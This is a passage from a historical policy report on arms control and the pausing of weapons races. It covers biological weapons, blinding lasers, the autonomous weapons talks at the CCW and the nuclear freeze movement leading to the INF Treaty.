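The treaty came before a catastrophe, but testing had already harmed people, most visibly the Marshall Islanders and the Japanese fishermen. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Campaigners in 1963 had no such estimate, and the harm they could prove was far smaller than the "Chernobyl-scale disaster" that Russell's executive thinks governments need. But it took nine years and a near miss with nuclear war to get from Bravo to a treaty.

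The treaty also largely removed the fallout that had made nuclear weapons a household worry, but left the risk of war to other negotiations. Kimball and Boese think this reduced the pressure for a full test ban. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but it disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. No comparable movement appeared in the United States until the 1980s.

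Boyer thinks the treaties gave people a misleading sense of progress, but he accepts that some of the relief was reasonable. The arsenals were growing, yet after 1963 the two governments seemed less likely to use them.

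## Weapons given up early: biological weapons and blinding lasers

The Partial Test Ban Treaty changed where three governments tested nuclear weapons, but they kept building them. In 1969 the United States went further and gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1995 it and other countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. Neither decision followed a catastrophe, so both seem to refute the claim that governments act only after a disaster, although the obvious objection is that these weapons were not worth having.

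### The American programme and the sheep at Dugway

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan also had programmes. Germany did little offensive work, but Japan did a great deal, and its army killed at least thousands of Chinese civilians by spreading plague and other diseases.

By 1969 the US Army had prepared seven diseases and toxins for use against people, including anthrax, tularaemia and botulinum toxin, as well as fungi to destroy wheat and rice. Fort Detrick in Maryland did the research and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents. During trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released live germs upwind of barges carrying monkeys, and many of the monkeys were infected. The trials suggested that one aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Its effectiveness in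 a war was uncertain, because sunlight kills many germs and the wind may change.

The public scandal that led to the end of this programme involved a chemical weapon. On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and over the following days about 6,000 sheep died or had to be killed in valleys nearly 30 miles away. The Army compensated the owner of most of the sheep but did not accept responsibility. In 1969 a television documentary and congressional hearings kept the subject in the news, as did an Army plan to send old chemical munitions across the country by train and sink them at sea. That July a nerve-gas leak injured about two dozen Americans at a base on Okinawa.

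Most people spoke of "chemical and biological warfare" as a single thing, so anger about nerve gas also put pressure on the germ programme.

### Meselson's argument and the review

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had been working on the problem of biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer at the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked an officer why the country wanted them. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson later recalled realizing that this was a reason to avoid them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping mass killing expensive. Developing a cheap alternative would show poorer states that such weapons worked and how to make them.

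He put this case to officials for the next six years. He also argued that germs would add nothing to the nuclear arsenal as a deterrent and were too unreliable for the battlefield, since their effects depend on the weather and take days to appear. In 1967 he helped organize a petition on chemical and biological weapons that about 5,000 scientists signed. Richard Nixon became president in 1969 and appointed Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him papers on the subject.

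Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a full review that April, and Kissinger ordered one in May. The reviewers considered chemical and biological weapons separately, which proved important. The president's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons, and Laird agreed, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Pine Bluff destroyed its stocks of agents for use against people in 1971 and 1972, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. The change therefore reached the fourth level, what competitors build, within about three years. However, a Senate inquiry found in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11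 grams of shellfish toxin.

### Which argument persuaded Nixon

In public, Nixon made a safety-first case against biological weapons, which his government had at the time. He said they had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics, and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

In private, Nixon seems to have relied on the strategic argument. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them against it, "we'll nuke 'em". His public warning about global epidemics also fit the biological weapons that might be developed later better than the ones he was destroying. Anthrax, tularaemia and most of the other agents the Army had prepared do not spread easily from person to person, so they were unlikely to start a global epidemic.

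The strongest evidence that public fear of accidents did not decide the matter is that Nixon kept the chemical stockpile. The sheep deaths at Dugway and the injuries on Okinawa involved chemical weapons, so public fear should have led him to give up nerve gas before biological weapons. Yet he promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Officials instead gave up biological weapons, which they considered less useful.

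Nixon had political reasons too. He was under pressure over Vietnam, and talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear missiles had opened the week before. The announcement let him appear as a peacemaker while giving up little military strength. But germ weapons had been of little military value for years, and no one had abolished them. The scandal and the scientists' campaign probably prompted Nixon to review the programme in 1969, and the strategic argument explains why he then ended it.

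### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban also covers the means of delivering them in war. Members may still study dangerous germs to make vaccines.

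The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. American officials accepted the lack of inspections partly because they had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. In a taped conversation with Kissinger on the day of the signing, Nixon called the convention a silly thing that did not mean anything.

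The Soviet Union signed the convention the same day, and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s leading Soviet scientists persuaded the government that the country was behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce better weapons. The government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization, to hide the work. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He said the wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, bred antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, and kept smallpox by the ton. As a defector he had reasons to exaggerate, but another defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told British intelligence about Biopreparat in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

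Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating as well. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass on false reports of a secret American programme. The reports' effect in Moscow is unclear. Without inspectors, though, Soviet leaders had no good way to confirm that the United States had stopped.

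### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States said publicly that it suspected an accident with a biological weapon.

Meselson thought for several years that the meat story was plausible. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team that interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory for about four kilometres, and animals had died along the same line much farther out. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. The team published its conclusion in 1994, fifteen years after the accident and after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

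By this report's definition, Sverdlovsk was a warning shot, but it had no restraining effect. Soviet leaders knew what had happened, hid it and moved large-scale anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. Because the programme was secret, Soviet citizens could not object to it, and the deaths of 66 people caused their government less political trouble than the deaths of sheep at Dugway caused the American government.

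### Did unilateral restraint fail?

The ban on biological weapons clearly failed to stop the race. The United States disarmed, but the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the Americans did not learn its full extent for about twenty years. The State Department maintains in its recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Anyone who proposes pausing another technology by signed agreement alone has to explain why the pause would not fail in the same way.

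As a decision about American security, it was much more successful. The United States still had its nuclear deterrent and lost nothing it had planned to rely on. In the worked example's terms, a government that sees little value in winning has a high C even if it is not especially frightened, so it may pause even when it expects its rival to race. The Joint Chiefs disagreed with that assessment, but after 1969 no American government reopened the programme, even after learning that the Soviets had cheated.

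It is harder to tell whether the world became safer. American restraint removed one source of accidents, but the Soviet programme created others. It also included contagious diseases that the United States had not prepared for use. The Soviet government might have expanded its programme anyway. Meselson's argument about poorer states has a mixed record. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, and apartheid South Africa had a smaller secret programme. Yet no country now claims a right to biological weapons, and the governments that have made them since 1972 have hidden them. This suggests the convention made the weapons shameful, though it didn't give other countries a way to detect them.

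Members tried to fix this. From 1995 they negotiated an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. (Civilian biologists were by then used to limiting some of their own experiments, which is a separate case.)

### Lasers designed to blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser strong enough to disable an enemy's gunsight can also burn the retina of the person looking through it, and by the early 1990s several countries were working on portable laser weapons. The US Army was about to buy one that fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical equipment, but Human Rights Watch reported that it could blind people about a kilometre away. It was one of roughly ten American programmes the organization identified. In 1995 a Chinese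 state company, Norinco, was offering a portable laser at arms fairs, and its sales material listed injuring eyes as a use.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and military lawyers between 1989 and 1991. The group found that doctors could do almost nothing for a burnt retina. A soldier with a bullet wound may recover, but one blinded by a laser would usually stay blind. The ICRC also warned that such lasers would be small and cheap enough for criminals and terrorists to obtain.

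The Pentagon opposed a ban on blinding lasers for years. Its lawyers argued that blinding a soldier could not be worse than killing him, which the law allowed, and commanders worried that a treaty would restrict rangefinders and target designators. In 1995 Human Rights Watch reported on the American programmes, and members of Congress and veterans' groups supported a ban. On 1 September Defence Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations. The Army cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the next month.

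Countries negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. They adopted the blinding-laser protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995, six weeks after Perry's announcement.

| The protocol bans | The protocol permits |
|---|---|
| Using lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, even if this is only one of their combat functions | Lasers for rangefinding, targeting and destroying equipment |
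| Transferring such weapons to anyone | Developing, making and keeping them |
| | Temporary dazzling |
| | Blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment |

The protocol's ban covers blinding the naked eye and people wearing glasses, but not someone looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Members must also take all feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers. The protocol does not provide for inspections. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the protocol had 111 members by May 2026, and people often cite it as a ban that came before the weapon's use.

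The blinding-laser case comes closer to a safety-first success than the biological one. Competitors were developing the weapons, campaigners described a harm that had not yet happened on any scale, and the leading military power changed its policy. But the campaigners' story was about cruelty to individual soldiers, and nobody thought blinding lasers threatened humanity. The protocol also left armies with nearly everything they wanted from lasers, because a weapon designed to blind people is fairly easy to define separately from a rangefinder.

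### Autonomous weapons in the same forum

Campaigners hoped to repeat this success with lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Members of the CCW held expert meetings on them each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a standing group of government experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members asked this group in 2023 to agree on the "elements" of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

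The experts agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026. They described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator intervening. This excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and the time. Under the elements, governments should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The experts also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

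Most states support going further. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority is enough, states voted 161 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 to 5 the next year (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

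These majorities are far larger than the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink thought could start a cascade, but they do not include the critical states.

The CCW's 128 members work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When they met in Geneva for their five-yearly review conference on 16 November 2026, they had several proposals to consider.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
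|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Campaigners replied that the consensus rule had already stalled progress for years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organization's deputy arms director accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule.

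Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but Russia could block the agenda alone. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

The members agreed to spend two more years on the text, and the experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts will now draft an instrument instead of listing what it might contain. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding agreement "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to immediate negotiations. One diplomat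 from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

The decision does not limit what anyone may build. Whether fully autonomous lethal weapons can still be banned before they are used depends on how they are defined. IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence that such weapons are in use, although armies have used AI-assisted ones in Ukraine and Gaza. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already done so in a few places.

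### Military value as an explanation

Sceptics can explain all three cases by arguing that governments ban weapons early only when they do not much want them. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas. The laser protocol did not ban the lasers that armies needed. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the countries reluctant to restrict autonomous weapons are those that have the technology.

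The rule is probably right about a good deal, but it is easy to apply with hindsight, because we tend to conclude that a weapon had little value from the fact that governments gave it up. Before these weapons were given up, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons and the Army was about to buy blinding lasers. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in the same years that American officials thought such weapons nearly useless. Military value is therefore partly a matter of belief, and Meselson and the Red Cross set out to change those beliefs. Meselson did it more with an argument about American interests than with fear.

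An autonomous weapon is also harder to define and to check than a laser built to blind. The same drone might operate with or without a human choosing its targets, and the only difference could be its software. A government that gave up such weapons would have to trust its rivals without being able to check that they had done the same, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons, but this time it would be giving up weapons its commanders expect to need.

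The order of events also differs. In 1969 and 1995 the United States changed its own policy first and an agreement followed, whereas in 2026 it argued against binding rules from the start. Even with American support, Russia could have blocked an agreement.

One result from Geneva does not fit the sceptics' rule well. Commanders should have little use for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, so a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons should have been easy to agree on. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC noted in a working paper that this ban had wide support among the experts, but they left it out of their final text.

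## The nuclear freeze movement and the end of the missile build-up, 1980 to 1987

Governments' decisions to give up germ weapons and blinding lasers are easy to explain, because armies could manage without them. Nuclear missiles were harder to give up because both superpowers relied on them for their security. In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads between them and were preparing more accurate missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and by 2000 their combined stockpiles had shrunk by almost two-thirds. No nuclear war preceded these cuts. If a safety-first narrative has ever helped to reverse a race between great powers, this is the most likely case.

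### The freeze proposal

In 1980, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. It had been aiming a new missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe since the late 1970s, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan. That month the NATO allies agreed to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and increased military spending. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a first-hand account by three physicists, his administration was convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The administration backed missiles accurate enough to destroy a large part of the Soviet strategic forces, which gave Moscow a reason to fear a first strike.

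Fear of war grew in the United States too. In *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Officials tried to reassure them. Thomas K. Jones of the Defense Department recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it".

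Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. Polls in the 1950s had already shown that Americans preferred a joint halt to nuclear testing over a unilateral one. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that the two governments freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, with verification. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral".

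Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly the campaign grew. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze voted for it. On 12 June, close to a million people marched in New York. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that held ballots on it, and about a third of the American electorate could vote on it. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

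Even so, most supporters still feared the Soviet Union. Overpeck notes that in 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze, and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. Reagan appealed to that suspicion in November 1982, when he said the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a freeze "since they are out ahead" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*). He also claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

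The freeze won symbolic support in Congress but did little to limit weapons. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected it in August 1982, then approved it by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. Three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. The Senate blocked the freeze that October. The Democrats included it in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily. By the late 1980s, the campaign had largely faded from public attention.

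The White House opposed the freeze but changed its own language early. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, organized officials from several departments to speak against the freeze around the country. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Terry Dolan, a conservative campaigner, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks Dolan exaggerated, but argues that officials did adapt their arms control policy to the public mood. Reagan's new language did not stop the American build-up, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

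### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In late 1983 a paper in *Science* gave people a new reason to fear nuclear war. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents for months, which they called a nuclear winter. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit in return could therefore still starve. In the terms of the worked example, C would be high even for a state whose first strike succeeded.

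Sagan also estimated that the threshold for nuclear winter might be between 500 and 2,000 warheads, when the superpowers had more than 50,000. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated best when they knew where the danger began, so even a rough number might have helped negotiators. But other researchers soon disputed his estimate, and by 1986 some climate models showed much milder cooling. The superpowers' later treaties did not use Sagan's threshold.

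The nuclear winter research reached both governments. Soviet scientists ran their own simulations, and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov and three colleagues testified about the subject at a forum in the US Senate (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that these models had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues. His statement is useful evidence, but he made it long after the event, and it does not show which decisions would have been different without the models.

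On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans, in almost half of all households with a television, watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. The film does not establish who started the war. Overpeck reports that the Defense Department had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union, and that the filmmakers went without its help rather than agree. They disagreed over whether the story should present the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons as the danger.

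Freeze campaigners organized viewing parties for *The Day After* because they expected the film to win people over, but it hardly changed what Americans wanted their government to do. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or American armaments, and the one surprising change was a rally in support of Reagan. But polls on policy may miss other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked people how much they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. Their results contradicted the impression from opinion polls that the film had little effect.

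Reagan had seen the film at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the viewing among the events that produced a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But in the same entry Reagan concluded that the United States had to do all it could both to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, so the film gave him a reason for his existing weapons policy. The historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks the film reflected the mood of the time more than it changed policy.

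### The Able Archer scare

NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83 from 2 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tension with the Soviet Union was already high. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and a Soviet satellite had falsely reported an American missile attack. The new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe.

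Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The strongest American evidence is a 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe at the time of the exercise. He reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert, including preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots had advised against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the State Department has since removed the memorandum from its official history of the period.

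In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses records from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. The Soviet warning system that had supposedly raised the alarm was still a research project in 1983. Soviet bloc officers knew Able Archer as a yearly exercise and followed it with interest. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the head of East German intelligence in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Soviet officials' memoirs treat the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment of 1983 and don't mention Able Archer.

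These accounts are partly compatible. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. Whatever the leaders believed, the air army's alert could have led to an accident or a mistaken response. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders were about to attack. Important Soviet and British records remain secret, so the size of the danger is unknown.

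Reagan's beliefs are more relevant than the actual danger to explaining why the public narrative changed. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, draws on a book by Miles to argue that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped persuade him to seek a more stable relationship, even if the belief was mistaken. But in a 1988 account reproduced by War on the Rocks (2021), McFarlane said Reagan thought the reports were part of a Soviet propaganda campaign. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, but the entry does not mention Able Archer. Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, two months before the British intelligence report that summarized the exercise.

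### New thinking in Moscow

In March 1985 Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. He argued in his "new thinking" that nobody could win a nuclear war and that neither superpower could be secure while the other felt threatened. When he met Reagan in Geneva that November, the two leaders endorsed the central claim of a safety-first narrative by jointly declaring that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

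Some of these ideas had come from abroad. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists, doctors and peace activists sometimes played a crucial role in influencing Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Wittner quotes Gorbachev telling an American newspaper in 1988 that the new thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists and antiwar groups. Gorbachev had reason to please the newspaper's readers, but his scientific advisers had been in touch with such groups for years.

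Velikhov is the clearest link. After Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for space-based missile defences, in March 1983, Velikhov organized a committee of Soviet scientists to work with Americans on arms control. Roald Sagdeev, his deputy and later his successor, led studies that advised the government not to copy SDI, because countermeasures would be much cheaper. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power.

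Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. Reagan refused to join him and continued American tests. Gorbachev still extended the halt through 1986, a unilateral sacrifice that the United States could observe.

Scientists also worked on verification, the problem that had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly monitor the two countries' test sites. Over a weekend, Velikhov got approval from the Soviet government, which had once resisted foreign inspectors. In July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with the group's own instruments to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

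The House voted in August 1986 to suspend American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. The Senate did not have enough votes to stop American testing until 1992, years after scientists had made a halt easier to verify.

A month before the workshop, on 26 April 1986, a reactor had exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Gorbachev later wrote that the accident had helped him imagine what a nuclear bomb would do. In a televised speech on 14 May he extended the test moratorium and again proposed a meeting with Reagan. Chernobyl cannot have started his policy, because he had begun the moratorium nine months earlier and in January 1986 had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. It probably strengthened views he already held and made Soviet secrecy harder to defend. Von Hippel and colleagues report that safety concerns after the accident also led the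 United States to shut down its plutonium production reactors.

### From Reykjavik to the treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 and discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons, within ten years. They came close to an agreement, which alarmed many of their own officials. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and they left without a deal.

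Gorbachev had made a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. The decision fitted the advice of the scientists who thought SDI would be easy to counter, though it also let him get the American missiles out of Europe. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

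The treaty banned nuclear and conventional land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared stocks, watched missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year at first. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

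The treaty did not require either side to destroy the missiles' warheads. A Reagan administration official told the Senate that verifying their destruction would be too intrusive. The missiles covered by the treaty had carried only about 4% of the superpowers' warheads, and both countries could still add long-range missiles.

### The arsenals after 1986

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
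|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 23,300 | about 40,000 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | about 33,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | about 12,000 |
| 2023 | 3,700 | about 4,500 |

The American figures are official and the others are outside estimates. They exclude retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

The American stockpile had peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, so the build-up of the early 1980s was more about accuracy and new missiles than numbers. The Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, which makes its later fall the clearer reversal.

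Most of the American reduction came after the INF Treaty. The stockpile fell by 8% between 1986 and 1990, then by more than a third in the next two years. In September 1991, a month after hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the short-range nuclear weapons that American forces had abroad and at sea. He acted without a treaty, and Gorbachev responded with similar measures. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Bush's government was worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons.

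### Three explanations and their dates

Historians credit the movement and its ideas, Soviet weakness under American pressure, or two unusual leaders. Each explanation implies a different timetable.

| Explanation | When policy should change | Dates that fit | Dates that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and ideas | In Washington at the height of protest, 1982–1983; in Moscow when someone who shared the ideas took power | Reagan's new language in April 1982; the Soviet test halt in August 1985 | New American missiles reached Europe in November 1983 |
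| Economic strain and American pressure | As Soviet growth slowed and American spending rose, from about 1981 | Soviet concessions in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed | The Soviets walked out of missile talks in November 1983 |
| Two unusual leaders | While Reagan and Gorbachev were both in office, March 1985 to January 1989 | Reykjavik in 1986 and the treaty in 1987 | The largest American cuts came under Bush |

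The best evidence that the movement influenced Washington concerns Reagan's willingness to negotiate. Wittner cites Reagan telling his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* also describes how allied European leaders pushed a divided administration towards talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981. Reagan then offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse.

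The movement also opposed the missiles that Reagan later traded away. If protesters had kept them out of Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up its SS-20s. This point and the treaty's resemblance to Reagan's 1981 offer are the best arguments that American pressure led to the treaty. Wittner also goes too far in claiming that both countries had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, since the United States put a new submarine missile, Trident II, into service in 1990.

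Economic strain explains why a Soviet leader would want relief from the arms race better than it explains why Gorbachev began by stopping nuclear tests. Western estimates put annual economic growth at around 2% in the early 1980s, down from about 5% in the late 1960s, and military spending at some 15% of national output. Shortly before Reykjavik, according to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev told colleagues that the country was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose a new arms race. But Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced similar economic trouble and did not change course. Scrapping intermediate-range missiles also saved little. The larger savings were in conventional forces, and Gorbachev did not announce big cuts there until December 1988.

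Gorbachev also gave up more than a purely economic bargain required. He agreed to destroy over twice as many missiles as the Americans did, dropped the demand to count British and French nuclear forces, and included the SS-23, a missile that his generals said fell below the treaty's range limit. He had also halted nuclear tests unilaterally, and the United States had not followed. He may have done all this because he feared nuclear weapons more than a temporary disadvantage, or because he needed good relations with the West to rescue his economy. Either motive could explain his actions, and he probably had both.

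Reagan also hated nuclear weapons before the events that supposedly changed him. In the "evil empire" speech, months before he saw *The Day After*, he called for the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals. But he spent four years as president without reaching an agreement, and he began making progress only after Gorbachev came to power. The leadership explanation accounts for the timing best, but it doesn't explain where Gorbachev got his ideas. Evangelista's research suggests that some came from the scientists and campaigners.

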